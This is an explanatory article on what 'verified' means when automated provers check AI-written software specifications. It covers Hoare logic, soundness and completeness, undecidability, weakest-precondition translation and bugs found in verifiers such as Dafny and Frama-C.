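# Guarantees from automated provers used to check AI-generated software specifications

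## What is claimed when a tool reports a program as verified

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do that is exact enough for a machine to reason about. A specification usually has a precondition, which restricts the inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the acceptable outputs for those inputs. For decades specialists wrote specifications and proofs by hand, and few projects could afford either. Language models now write both, often along with the program itself, and an automated tool reports the outcome as "verified".

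*From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury et al., 2026) gives a short example of a specification. The task is to count the whole numbers x from 0 to L for which ax² + bx + c is divisible by d. The precondition is that d is positive and L is not negative. The postcondition is that the result equals the number of such x. If someone calls the program with d = 0, the guarantee does not apply.

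### Testing some inputs, proving a claim for all

A tester runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. This doesn't establish how the program behaves on other inputs, and there are usually far too many to try. A list of three 32-bit integers can take 2⁹⁶ values, about 8 × 10²⁸, and a machine that tested a billion of them every second would need about 2.5 trillion years. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, tests more of them but has the same limit.

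In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem examined 123 open-source libraries that already had fuzz tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports bugs that had gone undetected for years. One of them, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, according to a Russian-language news report, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Few testers would try those conditions, but a proof can cover them without special difficulty because it treats the input as an unknown and applies to every permitted value at once.

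How such an argument goes is easiest to see on a small function. Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, use one called `upper_bound`, written for Verus, a tool that verifies programs in the language Rust:

```rust
fn upper_bound(a: &Vec<i32>) -> (ub: i32)
    ensures
        forall|i: int| 0 <= i < a.len() ==> a[i] <= ub,
{
    let mut ub = 0;
    for i in 0..a.len()
        invariant
            forall|j: int| 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] <= ub,
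    {
        if a[i] > ub { ub = a[i]; }
    }
    return ub
}
```

The function loops through a vector (a list) of integers. It starts with `ub` at 0 and raises it whenever it meets a larger element, so on the list 3, −1, 7, `ub` goes from 0 to 3, stays at 3, and then rises to 7. The `ensures` line is the postcondition that no element of the list exceeds the result. There is no precondition, so the claim covers every vector of 32-bit integers.

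The difficulty is the loop. It may run any number of times, and a proof cannot follow each pass separately. The developer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds at the start of every pass. Here it is that `ub` is at least as large as every element seen so far. Verus then has to establish three things:

1. The invariant holds on entry. At that point i is 0, the loop has seen no elements, and nothing can violate it.
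2. Each pass preserves it. After the loop body, `ub` is the larger of its old value and `a[i]`, so it is at least as large as all the earlier elements and the new one too.
3. On exit it implies the postcondition. By then i equals the length of the list, and "every element seen so far" means every element.

This is mathematical induction. If the developer left out the invariant, Verus could not prove the postcondition and would reject the function even though it is correct. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a program is wrong.

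### The tools

Verus and Dafny are program verifiers. Dafny is also a programming language, developed at Microsoft Research and now supported by Amazon. Both tools turn annotated code into verification conditions, formulas whose truth implies that the program meets its specification. They pass these to an SMT solver, a program such as Z3 or cvc5 that decides whether formulas over integers, arrays and similar theories can be satisfied. The solver checks each condition by searching for a counterexample. For the second obligation above, Verus asserts that the invariant holds before a pass and fails after it, and the solver looks for values that satisfy all of these assertions. If it answers "unsat", no such values exist and the obligation is proved. The developer writes the contract and the invariants, and the solver does the rest, producing a record of its reasoning only on request.

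In proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, a person writes out a proof, with some help from automation, and a component called the kernel checks every step. The system's soundness depends on this kernel, where soundness means that whatever the system accepts is true relative to stated assumptions. (Completeness is the converse, meaning that the system can accept whatever is true.) These systems have the strongest record in verified software, but also a reputation for requiring the most effort. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines. Erfan and colleagues cite a figure of 11 person-years for the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel in Isabelle.

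Language models have begun to take over the writing of proofs. In learned proof search, a trained model searches for proofs or guides the search. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports the surprising finding that Claude Code, Anthropic's then-new coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps alone, though it needed a human project manager. In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic started a largely autonomous run for Claude to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The final theorem depends on 29,511 others, and a recheck covered all of them.

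Models also write for program verifiers. Erfan and colleagues gave seven open-weight models competition problems to solve in Dafny. Nearly every attempt failed when the models had only the problem text. When they also received a method signature and could use Dafny's error messages to repair their work, Gemma 4-31B reached a verification rate of 90.91% over eleven problem sets.

The model only generates candidate proofs. A bad proof wastes computing time, but the tool rejects it. It is therefore reasonable to accept proofs from a system that often makes mistakes, though the tool protects only against the errors it checks for.

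### From intent to running code

The steps between what a person wants from a program and the instructions a processor executes are specification, formula, proof, check, and executable. For each step, it matters who or what does the work and whether a later step would catch an error. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the verdict to be true and that nothing else checks.

No tool can check the step from intent to specification, because the intent exists only in someone's head or in ordinary prose. Projects differ in who takes that step. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a proof about the code of the Signal Protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and a mix of models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. The team also put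 two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved each altered version insecure. This is some evidence that the specifications are not vacuous, although two bugs are a small sample. In the Anthropic project, Claude derived the specifications from the existing fuzz tests.

Erfan and colleagues let the models write the specification and program together. They warn of "vacuous verification", in which a program satisfies a trivial specification without solving the problem, so they ran the programs against community test suites. Even `upper_bound` has a weak specification, meaning one that allows two different outputs for the same valid input. For the list 3, −1, 7, both 7 and 700 satisfy it.

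The program verifier then translates the program and specification into a formula, without using a language model. Shah and colleagues print a simplified version of the formula for the second obligation that fits in half a page. The full formula is about 6,000 lines long because Verus adds a large prelude of axioms about vectors and other standard constructs. Anyone who relies on the verdict is therefore trusting that those axioms and the translation are correct.

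A proof about machine code requires a definition of the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents did part of this work for Signal, writing Lean definitions of 64-bit Arm instructions, registers and memory, and the way Linux processes operate. If one of those definitions is wrong, the proof is about a machine that differs from the real one. Libnanews' *Signal* puts the combined length of the specification and machine description, which readers must trust, at some 26,000 lines. The proofs that rest on them run to about 6.5 million lines.

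Agents wrote those 6.5 million lines and Lean checked them, so nobody has to take that part on trust. Rocq likewise checked Anthropic's proofs.

Dafny and Verus normally accept the solver's "unsat" without a second program to check it. Shah and colleagues count 519,367 lines of code in the solver Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, and they note that researchers have found bugs in existing solvers. One remedy is a certificate, a record of the solver's reasoning that a separate, simpler program can check. Sundance, the solver their paper introduces, produces one with every "unsat".

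Every one of these tools also has a bypass, a language feature that makes it accept a claim without proof. Examples are `assume` in program verifiers, `sorry` in Lean, and an added axiom in any of the tools. Bypasses have legitimate uses, because some claims have to be accepted unproved. Slides from Lean (2026) describe Anneal, a tool from a Google team for verifying "unsafe" Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler's usual memory checks do not all apply. Anneal lets developers mark an opaque operation as an axiom and state its pre- and postconditions. The surrounding proofs then depend on the developer having described the operation correctly.

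Finally, a proof about source code may not cover the program that runs. Verus checks Rust source code, but a compiler that Verus does not check turns `upper_bound` into machine instructions. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both avoided that gap by proving properties of compiled code, but their results do not carry over to a library compiled for another processor, because that is a different program. A proof can also cover only one component of a program. The compression code of lean-zip, a ZIP library written in Lean, had proofs, but a 156-byte file could still crash the program. *log who watches the watchers* explains that nobody had verified the part that reads the archive's headers.

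### The claim in full

With the missing parts put back, "verified" is short for a longer sentence: *this program, under these assumptions, meets this specification*. In symbols, write P for the precondition, Q for the postcondition and f(x) for the program's output on input x. The claim is then

A ⊢ ∀x. P(x) → Q(x, f(x))

or in words: from the assumptions A it follows that, for every input x that satisfies P, the output satisfies Q.

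For `upper_bound`, P is always true and Q is the `ensures` line. A, which contains Verus's axioms about vectors, is easy to overlook because it appears nowhere in the source code. Anyone who acts on the verdict also relies on Verus's translation, the solver's answer, the compiler and the hardware, all of which the formula leaves out.

The Signal result is much narrower than a headline may suggest. It covers one build of libsignal, Signal's reference library, compiled for 64-bit Arm under Linux with a little scaffolding around it. It does not cover the Signal app on a particular phone. The specification concerns confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain compromises, both when two people first connect and as their keys change during a conversation. Libnanews reports that the low-level cryptographic components are included only as contracts, which state what the components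 are supposed to do and which the proof assumes they meet. Anthropic's result is also limited. It covers 239 entry points into the libraries, for single-threaded, statically linked programs on RISC-V (an open processor design) in a modelled Linux environment. РБК-Украина relays the company's caution that the guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof.

### Why the question has become practical

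Until 2026 a reader could mostly leave these distinctions to specialists, because so little verified software existed. Verification has since come to require much less effort. Google DeepMind's researchers say that the Signal proof took four weeks and that such a task has historically taken expert teams years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, counts 180 million lines of proof in Anthropic's project, more than four thousand times the length of CompCert's development. Line counts measure length better than difficulty, and machine-written proofs about compiled code are long, but no human team could have written that much. Established engineering groups are also adopting verification. According to the Lean slides, Microsoft's team for the cryptographic library SymCrypt verifies Rust code as its engineers wrote it, with proofs that adapt when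 someone optimizes the code for new hardware.

Much of the motive for verifying software is security. Anthropic argues that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in ordinary software, so the standard defences no longer suffice. In the New York Times, Cade Metz names OpenAI and the startups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence among those building verification systems on Lean.

Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion, according to The Indian Express article *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it*. Its rival Harmonic announced in October that its model Aristotle, built for mathematical proofs, can now verify software in C and chip designs in Verilog, according to Soni in *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. &Truth has $70 million in funding. Most of these companies have a product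 to sell, so their claims about what it can do warrant skepticism.

Some of the doubts come from people who know the method well. "You can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct," Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the reporters on the Axiom story. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in a report by Inc. Russia that developers may feel falsely secure once AI writes the specifications as well. The same report quotes Will Wilson, who has an interest in the matter because he heads Antithesis, a software testing company. He says that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its tests then found more faults in the verified code.

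## What soundness and completeness theorems promise

A program can meet its specification even if no tool can prove that it does, and a badly designed tool can prove false claims. Logicians therefore define truth and provability separately and then ask how far they coincide. For programs, the usual definitions go back to Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which introduced the notation that textbooks now write as {P} S {Q}. This expression is called a Hoare triple, where P is the precondition, S the program and Q the postcondition.

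### Truth and proof

A triple is true if, whenever S starts in a state satisfying P and terminates, the final state satisfies Q. A state is an assignment of values to the program's variables. Whether a triple is true depends on how the programming language behaves and what the symbols mean, not on whether anyone can prove it. For example, Hoare lists three things a machine might do when it adds 1 to its largest integer: fail to complete the operation, return the largest integer again, or return 0. A proof that relies on one of these behaviors holds only on machines that do the same.

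A triple is provable if someone can write a finite list of lines that ends with it, where each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Hoare's system is small:

- The assignment axiom works backwards. Whatever should hold of x after `x := t` must hold of t beforehand, so {y + 1 > 0} x := y + 1 {x > 0} is an axiom.
- The composition rule joins two programs when the postcondition of one is the precondition of the next.
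- The consequence rule allows a stronger precondition or a weaker postcondition.
- The loop rule uses an invariant, as in the argument for `upper_bound`. If the loop body preserves P, then P holds when the loop ends, and the loop condition is false.

Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with all variables ranging over the non-negative integers:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
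    r := r − y; q := 1 + q
od
```

The invariant is x = r + y·q. It holds at the start, when r is x and q is 0, and each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, which leaves r + y·q unchanged. When the loop ends, r is smaller than y, so q is the quotient and r is the remainder. The formal proof takes twelve lines.

Logicians write ⊨ for "is true" and ⊢ for "is provable". Soundness and completeness are then two implications that run in opposite directions:

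- Soundness: if ⊢ {P} S {Q}, then ⊨ {P} S {Q}.
- Completeness: if ⊨ {P} S {Q}, then ⊢ {P} S {Q}.

Either one is easy to achieve alone. A tool that rejects everything is sound, and a tool that accepts everything is complete.

Hoare's system is sound, but the soundness theorem has a condition. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) states that a provable triple is true in any interpretation that makes all the assertions used in the consequence rule true. The division proof uses two such assertions, x = x + y·0 and the algebraic fact needed to show that the invariant still holds after a pass through the loop. Both are facts about numbers that the rules for programs take as given, so they belong to the assumptions A in the full form of the claim.

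### Programs that never end

Hoare's proof puts no condition on y. If y is 0, the loop subtracts 0 from r forever. The triple is still true, because no run that starts with y equal to 0 ends. Computer scientists call this kind of truth partial correctness. Total correctness also requires that every run from a state satisfying P ends. Hoare acknowledged that his axioms gave no basis for proving termination.

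Later rules make it possible to prove that a loop terminates. The person writing the proof names a termination function, an integer expression that never becomes negative and decreases on every pass, so the loop must stop. For the division program, adding y > 0 to the precondition and the invariant lets r serve as the termination function. Alan Turing had suggested a similar method in a 1949 talk.

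What "verified" means depends on whether the tool proved partial or total correctness. A program that loops forever is partially correct for every specification, even an absurd one, because partial correctness only restricts the results of runs that terminate. This is easy to miss in the formula Q(x, f(x)), which assumes that f(x) exists.

### Soundness theorems that were wrong

Some theorems about proof systems have turned out to be wrong. Cook (1978), in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, remarks that published rules for procedure calls usually contain technical bugs, including those in earlier versions of his own paper. He found some of these bugs while trying to prove the rules sound. The published version also needed a correction. Its definition of the language let a newly declared variable inherit the value left by an old one, which made certain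 triples true that his rules could not prove. The rules were therefore incomplete, though still sound.

A more serious case involves a set of rules for proving total correctness of recursive procedures. A 1981 survey stated without proof that the rules were sound, but by 1990 researchers had shown that they weren't. One rule let a proof that a call with counter n + 1 terminates assume that a call with counter n does. Another rule could then remove the counter from that assumption, turning it into "every call terminates". Apt and Olderog show that one can then prove termination for a procedure that does nothing but call itself twice. The fix was to treat the counter as a constant.

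Hoffman, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports a similar oversight in a published system for partial and total correctness. The system was unsound, and after he corrected it, one version turned out to be incomplete as well. All these languages are far smaller than Rust. A soundness theorem on paper is good but not conclusive evidence about a tool's rules, and it covers the printed rules, which may differ from those the tool implements.

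### Why no tool can decide every claim

A tool that was sound, complete and certain to stop with an answer could decide, for any program M and input w, whether M halts on w. The tool would check the triple {true} S {false}, where S is a program that ignores its own input and runs M on w. Every state satisfies "true" and none satisfies "false", so the triple is true exactly when S never halts, whatever its input. Since S only runs M on w, this means the triple is true exactly when M doesn't halt on w.

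Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M halts on w. If a program H could, one could write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite. D would then halt on its own text exactly if it didn't halt. This contradiction means that H cannot exist, so the tool cannot exist either.

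A tool for a general programming language must therefore lack soundness, completeness or guaranteed termination. Cook used the same triple to show that giving up termination alone is not enough. A machine can list all proofs in a system by writing out every finite text and keeping those that follow the rules. If the system were sound and complete, a proof of {true} S {false} would eventually appear in the list for every S that never halts. One could then run M on w while reading through the list, and eventually either M would halt or the proof that it doesn't would appear. That again would solve the halting problem, so every sound system leaves some true triples without a proof. Program verifiers are incomplete, and they usually also stop work on a hard problem after a time limit.

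Real computers have finite memory, so a tool could in principle follow one through all its states. This is little help in practice because a single megabyte of memory has 2⁸³⁸⁸⁶⁰⁸ possible states.

Like halting, useful specifications of program behaviour are undecidable in general. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) considered sets of numbers whose members a program can list and proved that no nontrivial class of such sets is decidable. For programs, this means that if some have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can sort all programs correctly into the two groups.

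The proof for `upper_bound` uses the behaviour "returns a number at least as large as every element of the list". Given a program M and an input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w, discards the result and then runs `upper_bound` on the list. The new program behaves like `upper_bound` if M halts on w and never returns otherwise. An algorithm that could decide whether any given program has the quoted behaviour would therefore solve the halting problem. The same construction works for partial correctness with a faulty function in place of `upper_bound`.

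Rice's theorem concerns tools that must work on all programs, so a tool may well succeed on every program that a particular team writes. The theorem also covers only programs' behaviour, so it doesn't apply to questions about their text, such as whether a file contains the word `assume`, which a simple search can always answer.

### Arithmetic and pure logic

Verification includes ordinary mathematics as a special case. If S is a program that does nothing, {P} S {Q} is true exactly when P implies Q. Verifying specifications that mention whole numbers can therefore require answering any question about whole numbers that the specification language can express.

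Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no reasonable set of axioms is enough to answer all of those. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and formal if a program can check whether a text is a proof. Adding an undecided statement as an axiom doesn't fix this, because the enlarged system has undecided statements of its own. Winskel's *Completeness of the Hoare rules* explains that Hoare's rules inherit this incompleteness.

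Cook proved that verification also stays incomplete when the specification formulas may use addition but not multiplication, even though an algorithm can then decide whether any given formula is true. This is because a loop can do things that such formulas cannot describe. The division program, for example, only adds and subtracts, but its invariant multiplies y by q.

Gödel also proved a completeness theorem, which is easy to confuse with his incompleteness theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, the completeness theorem was the main result of his 1929 dissertation. It concerns first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists" applied to individual objects. A formula is valid if it is true under every interpretation of its symbols, and Gödel proved that every valid formula has a proof. The incompleteness theorem concerns truth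 in one particular interpretation, the whole numbers with their usual operations. An arithmetic statement can be true there but false in another interpretation that satisfies the same axioms, which makes it unprovable from them.

Because every valid formula has a proof, a program that tries all proofs in order of length will eventually confirm any valid formula. If the formula isn't valid, the program may search forever, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can avoid this in every case. The two cases differ because every proof is finite, while some formulas have only infinite counterexamples. For example, the statement that no ordering gives every element a larger one is true of any finite collection but false of the whole numbers, so a search through finite collections would never find a counterexample.

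Verifiers benefit from this asymmetry because they need to confirm that a verification condition is valid, which an "unsat" result does. In pure first-order logic, every valid condition is guaranteed to have a proof, but this guarantee does not extend to formulas about the actual integers and their products. Practical solvers also handle "for all" incompletely for the sake of speed.

### Completeness with an oracle

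Hoare's rules alone cannot prove even the simple triple {true} x := 0 {x ≠ 1}. The assignment axiom gives {0 ≠ 1} x := 0 {x ≠ 1}, but completing the proof requires the fact that 0 ≠ 1, and the rules contain no facts about numbers. It seems unfair to fault the rules for this. Cook took all true assertions as given and asked whether the rules for programs are then sufficient.

He proved that they are, for a language with loops and non-recursive procedures, under two assumptions:

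1. The assertion language is expressive. For every precondition P and program S, some formula describes exactly the states that S can end in when it starts from P.
2. An oracle is available that supplies every true assertion in that language.

The hard part of the proof is the loop, which needs an invariant. Cook's invariant is the statement "these values can be reached from some starting values satisfying P by a finite number of passes". It holds at the start, after zero passes. Each pass preserves it, since one more pass is still a finite number. At the exit it implies Q, because the triple is true and so every state in which the loop can end satisfies Q. The expressiveness assumption guarantees that a formula for this statement exists. Ordinary arithmetic is expressive, since a single number can encode a finite run of a program.

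So every correct loop has an invariant that proves it correct, which is some encouragement to a person or a language model looking for one. But Cook's invariant only redescribes what the loop does, and showing that it implies Q can be as hard as the original problem. Useful invariants are simpler, and the theorem doesn't show how to find them.

No tool has the oracle, because it would have to supply all truths of arithmetic, and a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1936 implies that no mechanical procedure can even list them. *Completeness of Hoare Logic over Nonstandard Models* (2017), one of several attempts to find another form of completeness, describes this need for the complete theory as a weakness of the approach. Cook's theorem still helps locate a fault. If a true triple in his language has no proof, the missing piece is a fact about the data, and adding rules for loops or assignments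 won't help.

Some languages lack even this relative guarantee. Edmund Clarke proved in 1979 that no Hoare-style system can be sound and relatively complete for a language that combines recursion, procedures passed as parameters, nested procedure declarations, global variables and static scope (the program text determines which declaration a name refers to). Algol 60 and Pascal have all five. Clarke also claimed that dropping any one of the five would make such a system possible. His argument was wrong for global variables, and according to Apt and Olderog, a proof settled that case only in 1989. A completeness theorem for a small language is therefore weak evidence of completeness for a larger one.

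### Existence, search and checking

People use "complete" of three different things, and a claim about one of them can easily pass for a claim about another.

A proof system is complete if every true claim has a proof, but completeness doesn't guarantee that anyone can find that proof. The twelve-line proof for the division program exists whether or not the available tools can find it.

A search procedure is complete if it finds a proof whenever the system contains one. Checking every possible text in order of length achieves this, but it is too slow to be practical. Practical tools try a limited set of strategies, so they miss some proofs. A tool that never tries the invariant x = r + y·q will fail on the division program, even though Hoare's system contains a proof. A language model that proposes proofs is incomplete in the same way.

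A certificate checker is complete if it accepts every correct certificate in its format. This is much easier to achieve. Hoare noted that his assignment axiom has a purely syntactic pattern, so it is easy to check whether a text conforms to it. A checker goes through the lines one by one, compares each with the rules and stops at the end. It can therefore be sound, complete for its format and certain to terminate. The halting problem is no obstacle because the checker doesn't have to find a proof. If the checker lacks a rule that the certificate uses, it will reject a correct proof, which is inconvenient but safe.

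### What each verdict permits a reader to conclude

Most program verifiers are designed to be sound but not complete. With such a tool, a user can learn much more from some of the four common verdicts than from others.

| Verdict | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The claim is true, provided that the assumptions hold and the tool is sound as built | Whether the specification is the right one, and whether the program terminates if the tool proved only partial correctness |
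| Refuted with a counterexample | The proof attempt failed, and there is a concrete case to examine. If a real run on that input breaks the specification, the program is wrong | Until someone confirms the case, the program may be correct and an annotation too weak |
| Unknown | The tool's methods did not settle the question | Whether the claim is true. A different invariant or an extra hint may help |
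| Timed out | The search did not finish within the limit | Whether the claim is true. More time may help, or the search may never end |

The second row needs the most care, because a counterexample looks like proof of a bug. If a developer deletes the invariant from `upper_bound`, the solver's formula barely constrains `ub` after the loop. The solver can then report a violation of the postcondition in which the list contains only 5 and `ub` is 0. The formula allows this state, but the program never reaches it, because the function correctly returns 5 for that list.

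The last two verdicts are not evidence of either a bug or correctness. It would be a mistake to report a project with 95 conditions proved and 5 timed out as "95 per cent verified", since any of the five may hide an error that makes the program fail.

### Why some trust always remains

Everything in the "verified" row depends on the tool being sound, which requires at least that its underlying logic is consistent. In the usual logics, a single contradiction lets you prove every statement, including false ones. A cautious user might therefore want the system to prove its own consistency first.

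By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel's theorems*, outlines how this follows from the first theorem. Gödel constructed a statement G that amounts to "the system cannot prove G", and he showed that a consistent system cannot prove it. That argument is elementary enough for the system to carry out, so the system proves "if this system is consistent, then G". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent system cannot do.

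A system's proof of its own consistency would reassure nobody, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. A stronger system can often prove a weaker one consistent, but then the stronger system has to be trusted. Researchers who verify the kernel of a proof assistant use this approach by making an extra assumption.

The theorem gives no reason to think that the systems in common use are inconsistent. Their long use without a contradiction is evidence that they are consistent, though of a different kind from a proof. The failures that Cook, Hoffman, and Apt and Olderog describe had a more ordinary cause, slight errors in how the rules were stated.

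## Translating a program and its specification into logical formulas

With Hoare's rules alone, someone has to write the assertions that hold between statements. A program verifier works out most of them automatically. It starts from the postcondition and goes backwards through the code, statement by statement, until only formulas remain, called verification conditions. If the verifier generates one of these incorrectly, an incorrect program can pass no matter how reliable the solver is.

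### Weakest preconditions

The usual method goes back to Edsger Dijkstra, who in 1975 defined the weakest (least restrictive) precondition of a program S for a postcondition Q. This condition, written wp(S, Q), holds for exactly those starting states from which S is certain to end in a state satisfying Q. To show that S meets a specification with precondition P and postcondition Q, it is enough to prove that P implies wp(S, Q).

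Code without loops needs only a few rules:

- Assignment: wp(x := t, Q) is Q with t in place of x, as in Hoare's axiom.
- Sequence: wp(S₁; S₂, Q) is wp(S₁, wp(S₂, Q)), so the translator handles the last statement first.
- Branching: wp(if b then S₁ else S₂, Q) is (b → wp(S₁, Q)) ∧ (¬b → wp(S₂, Q)).

Take a program that replaces x by −x if x is negative and otherwise does nothing. For the postcondition x ≥ 0, the branching rule gives

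(x < 0 → −x ≥ 0) ∧ (x ≥ 0 → x ≥ 0)

This is true for every integer, so the program needs no precondition.

Literal substitution can make formulas enormous. If ten successive assignments each set a new variable to the sum of three copies of the previous one, the result contains 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies of the original variable. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, avoid this by naming each new value inside the formula. The simplified Verus query that Shah and colleagues print similarly uses a new constant, `ub_new`, for the value of `ub` after a pass through the loop.

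For a loop, the translator uses the developer's invariant to generate conditions for entry, a single pass and exit. If the loop must terminate, the translator adds a condition that the termination function decreases on every pass. The resulting precondition is sufficient but may be stronger than the weakest one.

After a loop, the translator keeps only the invariant and the exit condition as facts about the variables the loop changes. It also keeps earlier facts about other variables. In one of Nezamabadi and colleagues' examples, a loop adds up the numbers from 1 to n without assigning to n, so the fact n ≥ 0 is still available afterwards.

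Function calls work similarly. The caller must establish the function's precondition and may then assume its postcondition, but nothing else about its body. *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)* (Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a method that converts 1 to true and 0 to false. Dafny rejects the assertion that converting 1 gives true until the developer adds a postcondition. A weak specification can thus make proofs fail elsewhere. For example, code that calls `upper_bound` cannot rely on the result being an element of the list.

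### The conditions for `upper_bound`

Inv(i, ub) stands for the invariant, ∀j. 0 ≤ j < i → a[j] ≤ ub. The rules produce the three obligations as formulas.

**Entry.** The function sets `ub` to 0 and the loop starts with i at 0. Substitution turns the invariant into Inv(0, 0), which is

∀j. 0 ≤ j < 0 → a[j] ≤ 0

No j is both at least 0 and less than 0, so the formula is true.

**Preservation.** A pass runs the loop body and then raises i by 1. Going backwards, the translator first replaces i by i + 1 and then applies the branching rule to the body. The result is

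(a[i] > ub → Inv(i + 1, a[i])) ∧ (a[i] ≤ ub → Inv(i + 1, ub))

The verification condition is that 0 ≤ i < len(a) and Inv(i, ub) together imply this formula, for all values of i and ub. Both halves hold because the new bound is the larger of the old one and a[i].

When the loop exits, i equals len(a), so Inv(len(a), ub) must imply the postcondition. It does, because the two formulas are the same apart from the name of the bound variable.

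Translators also generate conditions that no developer wrote. Irfan and colleagues note that Dafny requires every program to terminate and to avoid errors such as division by zero or an index outside an array. In `upper_bound`, the loop's range guarantees that `a[i]` exists.

### What a soundness theorem covers

A translation is sound if the program meets its specification whenever all the generated conditions are true. Nezamabadi and colleagues prove soundness for total correctness. They show that if every method's precondition implies the weakest precondition of its body, then every method terminates and satisfies its postcondition when started in a state that satisfies its precondition.

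"Terminates" and "satisfies" have an exact meaning only relative to a mathematical model of the programming language, and the theorem assumes that the model is right. For example, the condition for the program that replaces negative numbers by −x is true for mathematical integers. But Java's 32-bit arithmetic wraps around, so negating −2,147,483,648 returns the same number. A translator that treated Java's `int` as a mathematical integer would verify a false claim, even though its rules are sound for the model. The simplified Verus query for `upper_bound` also treats 32-bit elements as mathematical integers, which is harmless there because the loop body only compares and copies them.

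Nezamabadi and colleagues' model differs from Dafny in how it initializes new arrays. The Dafny reference allows a new array to contain arbitrary values, whereas their model fills it with a default value, and their verification conditions include this as a fact. A program could therefore pass verification because it reads an element it never wrote and finds a zero. That is safe with their own compiler, which they prove correct for the same model, but the program's proof would not carry over to a compiler that leaves other values in the array.

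Sometimes the official definition of a language isn't clear enough to model. In *Randomised Testing of the Compiler for a Verification-Aware Programming Language*, Donaldson, Sheth and colleagues (2024) found ambiguities in the Dafny language specification while testing Dafny compilers, and their findings led to changes in the specification.

### Bugs in the translators

Nobody has proved the mainstream translators sound. Dafny first translates a program into Boogie, an intermediate language designed for verification, and Boogie's own tool then generates the formulas for the solver. *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* (Parthasarathy, Dardinier et al., 2024) puts the Dafny-to-Boogie translator at 17,200 lines of code and the Viper-to-Boogie translator at 8,500. Viper is a verification language that tools for Go, Rust, Python and Java build on.

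Translators that target Boogie are hard to get right. Boogie has no built-in heap, the memory where programs keep shared objects, so the translator has to represent it with ordinary variables and axioms. Developers also add faster encodings that are sound only in certain cases. One piece of the translation may depend on a check elsewhere in the generated program, so a change in one place can invalidate code that looks unrelated.

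One way to find errors in a verifier is to fuzz it. A crash is easy to recognise, but to detect a wrong verdict the tester needs to know the right one. Irfan and colleagues solved this problem for Dafny with XDsmith, a tool that generates random programs without inputs, loops or recursion, so each program has exactly one run and always terminates. XDsmith runs the program, records the values, and writes preconditions and postconditions of the form "x equals this value". It then adds assertions known to be true or false on that run. If Dafny accepts a program with a false assertion, it has a soundness bug. If it rejects a correct program, the cause may be a bug or ordinary incompleteness.

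Over three months the team found 31 new bugs, all of which Dafny's developers confirmed. Ten came from testing the verifier and 21 from testing the compilers. The ten include both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected programs, so fewer than ten are soundness bugs. The test programs had no loops, so the campaign did not test how Dafny translates loop invariants. Using two newer tools, Donaldson, Sheth and colleagues found 24 more compiler bugs, which XDsmith could not reach, and they class nine of these as soundness issues.

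Other tools have had similar problems. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) recounts how researchers tested Frama-C, a platform for analysing C code, on random C programs generated by Csmith. They found fifty bugs in Frama-C, which its developers fixed. Frama-C also exposed errors in Csmith.

Donaldson also helped build Equifuzz, which tests commercial tools that check a circuit against a model written in a C-like language. Chip companies rely on these tools to approve designs for production. Equifuzz generates complicated models that are equivalent by construction to trivial circuits, so any difference a checker reports is a false alarm. The counterexample in the report often contains the incorrect value that the checker computed for the model. The team could then use the checker to try to prove that the model produces that value. If this succeeded, the checker had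 proved a false statement. Equifuzz found several bugs in major products, including both false alarms and false proofs, and the vendors have fixed them.

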